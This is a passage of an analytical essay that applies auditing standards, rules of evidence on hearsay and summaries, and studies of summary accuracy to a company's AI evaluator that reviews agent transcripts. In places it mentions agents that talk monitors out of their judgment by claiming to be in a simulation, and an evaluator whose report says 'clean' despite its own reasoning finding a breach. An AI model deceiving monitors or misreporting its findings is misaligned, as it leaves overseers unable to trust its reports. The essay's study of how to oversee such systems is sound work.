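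AS 2605 is more explicit about when internal auditors' work can't be enough. If the amounts are material, and either the risk of misstatement or the subjectivity of the evidence is high, the auditor must test the matter directly, however good the internal auditors' work is. Examples include the value of assets that depend on major estimates, transactions with related parties such as a director's own business, and possible losses from uncertain events such as lawsuits. For smaller amounts with low risk and little subjectivity, such as whether a newly bought machine exists, the auditor may decide that direct testing is unnecessary.

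Auditors do some work directly because evidence from their own examination, observation or calculation is generally more persuasive than indirect information. As in the international standard, the auditor should test some of the internal auditors' work, using the same items or similar ones, and compare the results. Here too, the auditor alone is responsible for the opinion.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's financial controls, lets the auditor use work by a wider group, including other employees and outside firms that work for management. It has the same rule that an auditor should not use the work of someone with low competence or low objectivity, even if that person rates highly on the other.

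### Judging an expert without sharing the expertise

An auditor who doubts an internal auditor's stock count can recount the stock, but few auditors could recalculate an oil company's underground reserves. *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), by the PCAOB's inspection staff, notes that a specialist's work is often not entirely transparent to the auditor, who may lack both full access to it and the knowledge to follow it.

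The rules differ for a company's specialist, who helps produce the figures being audited, and an auditor's specialist, who helps check them. An auditor's specialist may be an employee of the audit firm or an outsider it has hired.

For a company's specialist, the PCAOB's *AS 1105* breaks the work into parts that an auditor can examine. A company's pension obligation, which an actuary calculates, illustrates them:

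- **Data.** The actuary uses the company's list of employees, with details such as their ages and pay. The auditor tests whether the list is accurate and complete, for example by comparing it with personnel records. If the actuary also uses outside data, such as published death rates, the auditor evaluates whether they are relevant and reliable.
- **Assumptions.** The result depends on how long pensioners will live and how fast wages will grow. The auditor compares the important assumptions with market information, the company's past experience, what is generally accepted in the actuary's field and the assumptions behind the company's other estimates.
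- **Methods.** The auditor evaluates whether the method suits the purpose and satisfies the accounting rules.
- **Relationships.** The auditor asks whether the company could influence the actuary's conclusions, for example through employment, other business or family ties.

The auditor also assesses the specialist's qualifications, experience and reputation, checks the report for disclaimers, and considers whether the result is consistent with the other evidence. The auditor doesn't have to redo any of the specialist's work, whereas the rules on internal auditors require some reperformance. The tests cover what goes into the calculation and whether the result is plausible, so an actuary's subtle technical mistake could pass all of them. If the auditor lacks the knowledge to evaluate even these parts, the remedy is to bring in another specialist.

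How closely an auditor must check a specialist's work depends on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the work to the auditor's conclusion, the specialist's ability and the company's influence over the specialist. The PCAOB's staff give contrasting examples. In one, a petroleum engineer estimates an oil company's reserves and reports to its chief financial officer, and a substantial part of the engineer's pay depends on the company's earnings. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence and should concentrate on the data, assumptions and methods that matter most to the result. In another, an experienced actuary from a well-regarded firm works on a pension figure that is just as risky and important, but has no other connection with the client. The auditor can give this work less attention than if the actuary were less able or more open to pressure.

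Under the PCAOB's *AS 1210*, which covers outside specialists whom the audit firm hires, an auditor should not use a specialist with too little skill. But if a relationship with the company affects the specialist's objectivity, the auditor may either hire someone else or do more checking. The less objective the specialist is, the more checking is necessary, and if the specialist's objectivity is low, the auditor must apply the procedures for a company's own specialist.

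This seems to conflict with the strict rule for internal auditors, which bars reliance on a team that lacks objectivity, however competent the team is and however much its work is checked. The rules may differ because the auditor can examine each part of an actuary's work. An actuary who favours the company has to do so through data, assumptions or methods, and the auditor examines all three. An internal auditor with the same bias can leave something out, and a general review of the work may not reveal the omission. The standards don't give this explanation, but it fits the difference between fabrication and omission.

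### What inspectors have found

Auditors don't always follow the rules on reliance, and PCAOB staff list several failures they have seen in inspections. In the plainest one, the auditor put the company specialist's report in the audit file and did nothing else to evaluate it. Other auditors ignored information in a company's annual filings that contradicted the specialist's report or the auditor's own risk assessment. Some identified a risk in a company specialist's estimates but didn't test the estimates properly, and some failed to bring in a specialist for a subject beyond their expertise.

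In another failure, which is harder to notice, the auditor tested the financial data that the specialist had used and gained an understanding of the main assumptions and methods, but didn't test other company data, such as geological measurements or the list of employees. The auditor had checked the inputs an accountant would recognise, but errors in the untested data could have affected the estimate just as much.

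These examples show that auditors sometimes accept a report with little or no checking, even when professional standards require checking and inspectors may look at the file. The staff give no counts, so the examples don't show how often this happens. They also don't show whether audits that rely heavily on other people's work miss more misstatements than audits that don't. ISA 610 and AS 2605 contain no error rates, so their conditions are best read as the profession's considered judgment about what makes reliance safe, not as measured results.

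In *PCAOB Auditing Standard 2605*, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, argues that the American standard's inquiries with management and staff lead to subjective assessments. It wants external auditors to check instead whether an internal audit team conforms to the IIA's own standards and has passed an outside quality assessment, which those standards require at least every five years. An independent assessment would add evidence that interviews with management can't provide. But the IIA is an interested party, since it writes the standards and awards the main professional certificate. A team that passed an assessment four years ago may also have changed since.

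### Recent changes

In *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment on PCAOB* (2026), the IIA points out that AS 2605, the PCAOB's main standard on internal auditors, remains substantially as adopted in 2003. It recommends the 2013 revision of ISA 610 as a model for updating the standard. The IIA also objects that AS 2605 provides no framework for evaluating internal audit evidence produced with the help of technology, and asks for the same criteria to apply whether external or internal auditors use AI.

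The PCAOB's agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, doesn't list AS 2605 among its current projects. PCAOB staff do plan guidance for auditors on AI ("super intelligence" in the agenda), covering how companies use it in financial reporting and how auditors use it in their own work.

The IAASB (2026) amended its standards, including ISA 620 on auditors' experts, to match new ethical requirements. According to the IAASB's *Experts Narrow-Scope Amendments* (2025), the revised ethics code guides accountants in evaluating whether an outside expert has the competence, capabilities and objectivity needed for the work. For audits, the amendments apply to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

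### Applying the conditions to a model that reads transcripts

The company's evaluator has much the same role as an internal audit team. It examines a large number of records, and the head of safety wants to use its reports instead of reading all the records. The three conditions apply fairly well to the evaluator.

To judge objectivity, the head of safety would ask who controls the evaluator. If the team that built the agent also writes the evaluator's instructions, chooses which transcripts it receives or can edit its reports, that team is like a manager who supervises their own auditors. The reports should go straight to the head of safety. The transcript itself can also influence the evaluator. In Anthropic's tests, the monitors that accepted an agent's claim to be inside a simulation had no conflict of interest in the usual sense, but they let the agent override their judgment.

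Auditors look for experience in the type of work in question. A model evaluator likewise needs good results on transcripts like the company's own, not just a high score on a general test. The test should include long transcripts, since two of the monitors in *The Oversight Gap* would have passed one that used only short sessions. The evaluator may also need local knowledge, such as which suppliers the company has approved.

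A systematic approach would require fixed written instructions, a record of which version of the evaluator produced each report, and a check that the evaluator received the whole transcript. The company would also need a procedure for runs where the evaluator crashed or returned no answer, so that nobody counts them as clean. A new model or a change in the instructions can alter the error rates, so either should prompt a fresh assessment, as a new internal audit team would.

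The limits on judgment suggest separating questions of fact from questions of judgment. Whether an agent emailed an outside address is a factual question, like whether a machine exists. Whether the email amounted to serious misconduct may depend on the user's wishes, the contents of the message and the company's rules. An auditor in the head of safety's position would rely on the evaluator more for the first question than for the second, which is a reason to ask the evaluator for a ledger. The auditor would also personally examine the cases with the most at stake.

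When the evaluator knows more than the overseer, for example because the agent's task is to design a chemical process, the rules on specialists fit better. A head of safety who knows no chemistry can check the *data* by confirming that the evaluator received the full transcript. The company can verify an *assumption*, such as that an unfamiliar address belonged to an approved laboratory. The *method* might be to judge each step separately, which would miss a breach spread over several steps. If the evaluator and the agent are versions of the same model, that *relationship* is a reason for more checking.

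### Where the comparison fails

Some of the evidence auditors use to judge people has no equivalent for a model. An internal auditor may belong to a professional body that requires objectivity and can discipline members who lack it. A specialist has a licence and a reputation to protect. A model has no career to lose, so a good record gives less assurance that its next work will be careful. Auditors also ask people about their interests and relationships, but a model's answer to such a question is just more output from the system whose reliability is in doubt.

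A company can test a model evaluator far more thoroughly than an auditor can test a person. It can insert misconduct into hundreds or thousands of harmless transcripts and count how many cases the evaluator reports. The company knows where it inserted the misconduct, so nobody has to read each transcript to establish the right answer. The results are informative only if the planted cases resemble real misconduct and the evaluator doesn't treat them differently.

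Some of these tests measure objectivity directly, whereas auditors mostly have to infer it from reporting lines and pay. The company can give the evaluator a transcript, then give a fresh copy of the model the same transcript without the agent's explanations, and see whether the verdict changes. The fresh copy has not seen the first version, which a human reviewer would remember. The company can also do what Khullar and colleagues did and present an action as either the evaluator's own earlier work or someone else's.

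If the company uses the same model and instructions throughout, test results apply to every later report on similar transcripts, while one internal auditor's test results are weak evidence about a colleague's work. But a blind spot in that model can affect all 10,000 reports. A team of people might share the blind spot too, though differences in training and experience give some of them a chance of noticing what the others miss.

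Reperformance is the part of audit practice that is easiest to imitate badly with AI. It would be easy to run the same model or a similar one over the transcripts again, and the results might often agree, but much of that agreement could come from shared errors. Reperformance has to be independent to be useful, and for at least some transcripts that means having a capable person read the raw evidence and reach a conclusion before looking at the evaluator's report.

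## How courts decide whether to accept second-hand accounts and summaries

Jurors can't go back and watch a car accident the way an auditor can recount stock, so courts limit which second-hand accounts they may hear. Federal courts in the United States follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975. The official text, the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), lists more than twenty sets of amendments since then. The rules have one set of tests for what people said outside court and another for summaries of long records. Neither set fits an AI model's report well, and judges and lawyers have been arguing about what tests should apply instead.

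### Hearsay and its four dangers

*Hearsay* is a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. If a neighbour testifies, "Anna told me the van went through a red light," Anna's statement is hearsay when a party uses it to prove that the van did so. It is not hearsay when a party uses it only to prove that Anna was conscious after the accident, because then it doesn't matter whether she was right about the light. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies.

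The same distinction is useful for an agent's transcript. If the agent tells a customer that the refund period has expired, the transcript is good evidence that the agent said so, but much weaker evidence that the period has expired or that the agent refused the refund.

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, explained the distrust of hearsay by splitting the listener's reasoning into two steps. From Anna's words, the listener infers what she believed, and from her belief, what happened. The first inference fails if her words were ambiguous or insincere. The second fails if she misperceived the event or remembered it badly. A model's summary of a transcript can go wrong in four similar ways:

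| Danger | A human witness | A model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "He took the bag" could mean that he stole it or that he carried it for its owner | "The agent contacted the supplier" could describe a routine order or a leak |
| Insincerity | The witness lies to protect a friend | The evaluator's reasoning identifies a breach, but its report says "clean" |
| Misperception | The witness mistakes a blue van for a black one | The evaluator mistakes an outside address for an internal one |
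| Faulty memory | The witness confuses two days | The evaluator leaves out an early action by the end of a long transcript |

The comparison doesn't require a model to have beliefs or memories like a person's. It fits insincerity least well, but an overseer can compare a verdict with the written reasoning behind it without deciding what the model believed. The four problems also need different remedies. A follow-up question may resolve an ambiguity, but someone has to check the transcript to find a misread address.

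In a trial, the main remedy is *cross-examination*, in which the opposing side questions a witness who has sworn to tell the truth. A lawyer could ask Anna what she meant, whether she knew the driver, where she was standing and how long ago it happened. The neighbour can answer questions only about the conversation with Anna.

Courts have less reason to exclude an earlier statement when the person who made it is in court to answer questions. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the federal rules, discussed an amendment planned for December 1, 2026. The amendment would stop the hearsay rule from excluding a witness's earlier statement that contradicts their testimony.

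### What the exceptions treat as signs of reliability

Rule 803(6), the exception for business records, covers much of the paperwork in commercial trials. Someone with knowledge of an event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The organisation must have kept such records as a regular part of its activities. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or method of preparation makes it untrustworthy. Regular records tend to be more reliable because staff who make the same kind of record every day get practice, and a business that relies on its records has reason to correct errors in them.

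A record that an organisation makes with a lawsuit in mind lacks some of these safeguards. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway official had interviewed a train's engineer two days after a level-crossing accident. The engineer died before the trial, and the railway offered his signed statement as a business record. The Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because such reports were useful mainly "in litigating, not in railroading".

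By this standard, a payment log that the company uses to run its accounts is better evidence than an explanation the agent writes after a reviewer has questioned the payments. The ledgers that Nagarajan and colleagues studied fall between the two. They are written only for review, but the model writes them before anyone has chosen a rule to check, so it can't adjust the facts to suit a particular accusation.

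Rule 805 requires each layer of hearsay within hearsay to have its own exception. A New York court applied the same idea in *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), which concerned a police officer's report of a road accident. The officer had a duty to report accurately, but the bystanders who told him about the accident did not, so the report was not admissible as a business record. Interview notes and AI-drafted police reports also contain more than one layer of hearsay.

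Suppose the company's evaluator writes, "The user had approved the payment." It may have taken this from a message in which the agent said so. The overseer then depends on what the user said, how the agent described it, and how the evaluator described the agent's message. Even if the evaluator copied the message perfectly, it could still pass on a false claim. The evaluator should therefore write "the agent wrote that the user had approved the payment" unless the user's own message is in the transcript. Anthropic's monitors failed to make this distinction when they accepted an agent's claim to be in a simulation.

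Rule 807, the *residual exception*, allows a court to admit a statement that fits none of the standard exceptions. The court must find the statement sufficiently trustworthy, given the circumstances in which the person made it and any evidence that corroborates it. The statement must also do more to prove the point than any other evidence that the party offering it can obtain through reasonable efforts, and that party must give the other side notice.

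Until 2019, the residual exception required guarantees of trustworthiness "equivalent" to those of the standard hearsay exceptions. Capra (2017), in *Expanding (or Just Fixing) the Residual Exception to the Hearsay Rule*, criticised this test because the standard exceptions differ so much. Courts admit business records because they are kept regularly, and *excited utterances*, such as a shout during an accident, because shock is supposed to leave no time for reflection. Judges could therefore choose whichever comparison suited the result they wanted. One court admitted job offers by comparing them with very old documents, whose exception, in Capra's view, had no real guarantee of reliability. Another court excluded consumer complaints by comparing them with statements to doctors, one of the more trusted categories.

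A company could make the same mistake by approving an AI evaluator because it is "as good as the current process". That standard is easy to meet if the current process is a tired employee reading one transcript in a hundred. The company would do better to check whether the evaluator makes few enough errors for the decision at hand.

The requirement to look for better evidence also applies well to transcripts. If the disputed payment takes up half a page, the overseer should read that half-page instead of the summary. If the company has deleted the transcript, the summary may be the best evidence left, and corroboration, such as the bank's record of the payment, matters more.

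### When an expert repeats an absent colleague's findings

Experts often depend on other people's work. A doctor may form an opinion from a radiologist's report and a nurse's notes. Rule 703 allows an expert witness to rely on facts or data that would be inadmissible on their own, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of information. The rule also limits how much of this information the expert's side may disclose to the jury, because jurors might treat it as proven.

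*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) limited how prosecutors can use such testimony. A state laboratory analyst had tested substances that police found with the defendant, but she left the laboratory before the trial. Another analyst, who had taken no part in the tests, read her notes and report and told the jury that the substances were illegal drugs, which the prosecution called his independent opinion. The state court accepted his testimony, reasoning that he had mentioned her findings only to explain the basis of his opinion.

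The Supreme Court rejected that theory. The absent analyst's findings supported the expert's opinion only if they were true, so the jury had in effect heard them as evidence of their truth. The Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to question people who make *testimonial* statements against them, roughly statements made for use as evidence. The Court did not decide whether the analyst's notes and report were testimonial.

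Lower courts now disagree about how far the decision reaches. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes a survey in which most courts that had considered the question held that an expert may not rely on testimonial hearsay, even without repeating it to the jury. The committee expects the Supreme Court to settle the matter and has put aside any change to Rule 703.

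The constitutional right has no equivalent in a company's internal review, but the reasoning behind it applies. Suppose a highly capable model writes a confident assessment using only a cheap model's notes. The assessment is sound only if the notes are true, but an overseer who sees the capable model's name on the report might assume that model had read the transcript. The report should state which material each model read.

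### Rule 1006 and summaries of long records

A fraud trial may involve 60,000 bank transfers, too many for a jury to examine one by one. Under Rule 1006, a party may use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of writings, recordings or photographs too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. This is the closest parallel in evidence law to the problem of the 10,000 transcripts.

A December 2024 amendment corrected several mistakes courts had made. According to the committee's note, published in *Federal Rules of Evidence*, some judges had told juries that such summaries were "not evidence". Others had required the parties to put all the underlying records into evidence first, and others had rejected a summary because some of those records were already in evidence. Under the amended rule, the summary itself is evidence, whether or not the jury also receives the records. The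 committee accepts that in most cases the summary may be the only thing the jury examines about a large set of documents.

The rule attaches conditions to this reliance:

- The records must themselves be admissible. A party can't turn inadmissible gossip into evidence by putting it in a spreadsheet.
- The party must make the originals or copies available to the other parties, to examine or copy, at a reasonable time and place. The judge may also order the party to bring them to court.
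- The summary must pass Rule 403, under which a judge can exclude evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion. The note gives inaccurate and argumentative summaries as examples.

A chart that only helps jurors follow other evidence is an *illustrative aid*, and a different rule covers it. A diagram of how money moved between companies might be one if a witness has already proved each transfer. If the diagram is the jury's only evidence of the transfers, it has to meet the conditions of Rule 1006.

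Under auditing standards, reliance on someone's work depends on how capable and independent they were. Admission under Rule 1006 depends more on whether someone else can check the result. If a junior employee prepared the chart of 60,000 transfers for one side's lawyers, the employee's lack of expertise and independence would not automatically rule it out. In practice, the person who prepared or supervised a summary usually testifies about how it was made, so the other side can question that person as well as examine the records.

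### Why access helps even when few people use it

Jurors who rely on a Rule 1006 chart normally don't check it against the records. The opposing side can check it, has a reason to, and can tell the jury what it finds. Jurors can therefore put some trust in a chart that survives this process, even though they haven't seen the records themselves.

Giving the other side access to the original records can also discourage dishonest summaries. Suppose leaving out one transfer would improve a party's position by $50,000 if nobody noticed, but getting caught would cost the party $450,000 through lost credibility and a worse outcome. The omission pays only if the probability of discovery is below 10%, since at 10% the expected gain and loss are both $45,000. The other side can keep the probability above 10% without examining every transfer, particularly if it knows which ones matter.

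This deterrent doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A summariser who misreads a date doesn't know there is anything to hide, so only an actual check will find the error. The judge must also make sure that the other parties have a fair opportunity to evaluate the summary, which they wouldn't have if the evidence arrived as a million unsorted pages the night before trial. For agent transcripts, a fair opportunity would mean complete, searchable files and enough time to read the important ones.

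The full set of records can reveal what a summary omits, which a list of quotations cannot do. A defendant who receives all 60,000 transfers can find the repayment that the prosecution left off its chart. But a summary can also mislead because its author chose the wrong records to summarise. If the prosecution leaves out an entire bank account, that account's statements may not be among the records behind the chart. Anthropic's wider search had a similar weakness, because someone could read every transcript that Claude reviewed and still learn nothing about those the first scan excluded.

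### Do jurors give hearsay the right weight?

Excluding hearsay makes most sense if jurors would give it too much weight. Capra mentions a counterargument that the rule keeps too much evidence from juries that can discount it.

Experiments with mock jurors have produced mixed results. In *Juror Decision Making and the Evaluation of Hearsay Evidence*, Miene, Park and Borgida (1992) showed people a simulated computer theft trial. An eyewitness's testimony made them more likely to convict, but a second-hand account of what the eyewitness had seen made little difference. In *The Believability of Hearsay Testimony in a Child Sexual Assault Trial*, Golding, Sanchez and Sego (1997) found that people largely believed an adult who repeated a child's account, and returned more guilty verdicts as a result. How much people discount hearsay seems to depend on the case, perhaps because jurors understand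 why a young child isn't testifying but wonder why an adult eyewitness has stayed away.

Neither result shows whether people discount the right reports. The earlier example of an outside email shows how much the correct discount can vary. Someone who saw the email directly would multiply the odds of misconduct by 50. The table shows the effect of hearing about it from each of three evaluators, starting from a 1% probability of misconduct.

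| Evaluator's hit rate | False-report rate | Odds multiplied by | Probability of misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 45 | 31% |
| 80% | 2% | 15 | 13% |
| 60% | 10% | 3.3 | 3% |

A cautious reader who treated every second-hand report as if it came from the evaluator in the middle row would give far too little weight to the best evaluator and far too much to the worst. To do better, the reader needs information about the evaluator, like the information cross-examination can provide about a human witness.

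### The dispute over AI output

The hearsay rule applies to statements by a person, so it doesn't clearly cover a machine's output. The rules on experts don't clearly cover it either if no expert testifies. For example, a police officer could run a photograph through a facial-recognition program and report the match to the jury without knowing how the program works. Furman, the judge who chairs the advisory committee, describes such a witness as having merely "pressed the button".

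The committee thinks hearsay law is a poor fit for AI because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. It sees AI evidence as closer to expert testimony, where a method that jurors don't understand can hide an error. In August 2025 it published a draft Rule 707, which would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability requirements of Rule 702, the rule for experts. The evidence would have to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

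Public comments were mixed. Grimm and Grossman (2026) supported the link to Rule 702 because judges and lawyers already know how to apply it. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) argued that the premise was flawed because AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. Some critics wanted the committee to wait for a clearer problem, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

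In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

The draft's explanatory note lists questions for judges that would work almost as well for a company assessing an evaluator. They include whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, whether the other side has access to it, what records it keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, a court should usually find its reliability unproved, though an expert could overcome this by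 explaining how it was trained and showing that its error rate is low.

The committee also distinguishes authenticity from reliability. A certificate can establish that a printout came from a particular program, but the program may still be wrong. Courts sometimes confuse the two, partly because Rule 901(b)(9), a rule on authenticity, mentions processes that produce "an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examined 19 federal opinions from 2020 to 2026 that discussed this rule and found several that did so. A company can make the same mistake by recording which version of its evaluator produced each report and treating that record as evidence that the reports are right.

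Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming article. Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, although a witness generally can't repeat another person's statement to prove that it is true. Under his proposal, courts would use the hearsay framework to decide which AI statements to admit.

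The lack of cross-examination is a weak reason to keep AI output outside the hearsay rule, since courts exclude Anna's statement for the same reason when she isn't there to answer questions. It is a better argument about remedies, because a party can often call Anna if the court excludes the neighbour's account, but it can't call a model as a sworn witness. AI evidence would therefore depend heavily on the hearsay exceptions, some of which are based on human psychology. The theory behind the exception for excited utterances, for instance, doesn't obviously apply to a language model. The business-record and residual exceptions would adapt more easily because they depend on routine, circumstances and corroboration.

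A language model can answer questions about its report, although the committee is right that nobody can cross-examine it in the legal sense. Its answers may be after-the-fact justifications, and it faces no penalty for a false one. Testing a fresh copy of the evaluator can also help. For example, if the evaluator flagged an email to an outside address, the overseer can replace the address with an approved supplier's and see whether the fresh copy still flags the email. If it does, the outside address probably didn't cause the flag.

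The two proposals also cover different things. Draft Rule 707 mainly concerns whether the system works, while hearsay exceptions concern the origin and circumstances of a particular statement. An evaluator with excellent test results can still write a bad report on an unusual transcript, and an untested model can write a report that a bank record corroborates. An overseer can check both the evaluator's general performance and the circumstances of the particular report.

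Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft for comment until technology experts had examined it in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away, and the essay on Rule 901(b)(9) gives December 2029 as the earliest date. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes were necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, which suggests they may shelve it but is not a formal decision.

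The deepfake draft, Rule 901(c), concerns the raw evidence itself. A party who claims that a recording is an AI fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not recommended adopting the draft, partly because few courts have faced the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with such a challenge. Similarly, a company that lets its agents edit their own transcripts can't settle a dispute by reading one, because an agent may have altered it.

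### Using the rules without a trial

An overseer can apply several of these tests outside a courtroom by tracing each claim through its layers, preferring records that the company would have kept anyway, and reading the original when it is easy to obtain. Other parts of the system depend on features of a trial that an internal review usually lacks.

A court can still decide a claim after excluding the only proof of it, because the party with the burden of proof loses. A head of safety who rejects an unreliable report still has to decide whether the agent stays in service. The company could set a default in advance, for example that an agent without acceptable evidence of safe behaviour may not make payments. Without a default, the overseer may be tempted to use a bad report because there is nothing else.

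In a jury trial, the judge decides what the jury may see, so jurors never have to ignore a statement that the judge kept out from the start. An overseer who reads a vivid but unreliable accusation may still be influenced by it after deciding to disregard it. A company could similarly divide the roles by having one person check the evaluator's test results and the completeness of its reports before another reads the conclusions.

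The opponent is the hardest feature of a trial to replace. A defendant in a fraud trial has a strong reason to look for errors in the prosecution's chart and often knows where to look, because he remembers, for example, a repayment that the chart omits. Nobody has a comparable interest in most of the 10,000 transcripts. The team that built the agent would probably prefer a clean report, and the head of safety may be under pressure to approve it.

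The company could pay someone to act as the opponent, with a reward for each serious error found, but that person would not know where to look. In the running example, 20 of the 9,722 transcripts reported as clean are bad, so a challenger choosing at random would read about 486 transcripts for each bad one found. At $150 per transcript, finding each bad one would cost about $73,000.

The people whose money or data an agent handled are in a better position. If the company gave them the reports and transcripts of their own runs, they might quickly recognise a payment they never requested. They would be less likely to notice harm to someone else, such as a supplier whose details the agent sent to a stranger.

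## How faithful summaries of documents and interviews are

Auditing standards and rules of evidence set conditions for relying on a summary, but they don't give error rates. Researchers can measure these by comparing summaries with their sources. Most recent comparisons test AI models, but studies of human note-takers are also useful because an overseer who distrusts a machine's summary may have to rely on a person's.

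### What investigators leave out of their notes

When an investigator interviews a child about suspected abuse, the questions matter as well as the answers, because a leading question can produce an unreliable answer. *Accuracy of Investigators' Verbatim Notes of Their Forensic Interviews* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2000) compared notes of 20 such interviews in Israel with audio recordings. The notes were supposed to be verbatim, but they lacked 57% of what the interviewers said and 25% of the relevant details the children gave. The investigators matched only 44% of the children's details to the right type of question. They also tended to record a more open question than the one they had asked, which made their interviewing look better than it was.

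Taking notes during an interview is difficult partly because the interviewer has to listen, write and think of the next question at once. In *A controlled analysis of professionals' contemporaneous notes of interviews* (Cauchi, Powell and Hughes-Scholes, 2010), 107 experienced investigators only had to listen and take notes while someone read an interview aloud for 15 minutes. They still left out 39% of the abuse-related details.

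Summaries can distort and add details as well as omit them. Milne, Nunan and colleagues (2022), in *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, compared 15 British police statements, mostly about thefts, with recordings of the interviews behind them. Every statement contained errors, although the witness had signed each one as accurate. Added together, the published counts show that officers left out about 17% of the details the witnesses gave and got another 7% wrong. About 8% of the details in the finished statements were neither mentioned by the witness nor background facts such as an address. One officer added the sentence "There were no obstructions to my view." Another left out a witness's remark about not actually having seen any damage. Either change could affect a trial, but in these percentages each would count as only one detail among hundreds.

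The samples are small, and one person did most of the coding for the British study, but the results still set a realistic standard. A trained professional's notes can easily lose a sixth to two-fifths of the relevant details, and a signature from someone who was there doesn't show that the notes are accurate.

### Checking claims and checking coverage

Milne and colleagues checked whether each detail of an interview appeared in its statement, then looked for details in the statement that had no source in the interview. Studies of AI summaries use the same checks, though many use only one of them.

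A *claim check* splits the summary into single claims and compares each with the source. A *coverage check* starts from a list of the source's key facts and looks for each one in the summary. The scores are:

claim accuracy = supported claims / all claims in the summary

coverage = key facts found in the summary / all key facts in the source

Suppose the four key facts of a run are the agent's three invoice payments and its email of the supplier list to an outside address. A summary that reports only the payments has 100% claim accuracy and 75% coverage. If it reported only one payment, its claim accuracy would still be 100%, but its coverage would fall to 25%. A claim check can't find the missing email because it checks only the claims in the summary.

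Asking an AI model whether a summary leaves anything out isn't a reliable way to find omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using 500 pairs of medical consultation notes that differed by one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. AI judges read the transcript of the consultation and scored both notes. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions, improving them automatically and having several judges vote didn't make the detection of omissions good enough to use. The researchers think this is because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine.

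The model performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this check caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. At these rates, a flag multiplies the odds of an omission by about nine for the first version and six for the second. A clean result lowers the odds by only about a fifth for the first and a third for the second, so with either version it is weak evidence that a note is complete.

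A coverage check also depends on who decides which facts are key. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, given a written grading guide, reached 0.66.

Some studies compare the AI's summary with an expert's instead of making a list. That works only if the expert's summary is reliable. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts, and all 98 had at least one material discrepancy. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A faithful AI note would lose marks for disagreeing with such a reference.

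### Clinical notes

The most detailed measurements are of *AI scribes*, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 notes sentence by sentence. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model long since replaced, wrote the notes from transcripts of 25 consultations, under 18 different set-ups. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and judged that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained relevant information that the notes left out.

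Even rates this low can add up, because a note has many sentences. The doctors classed 84 fabrications and 286 omissions as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is about one major fabrication for every five notes and two major omissions for every three notes. A fabrication was more likely to be major (44%) than an omission (17%), but most major errors were omissions because omissions were much more common.

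The omission rate is also low partly because its denominator includes every sentence in the transcript, even greetings and small talk. If only a fifth of the sentences had mattered, GPT-4 would have missed about 17% of those. Results also varied widely between set-ups, and one of the best produced two major fabrications and no major omissions in 25 notes. The researchers were developing their own scribe, so they had an interest in showing that it could be made safe.

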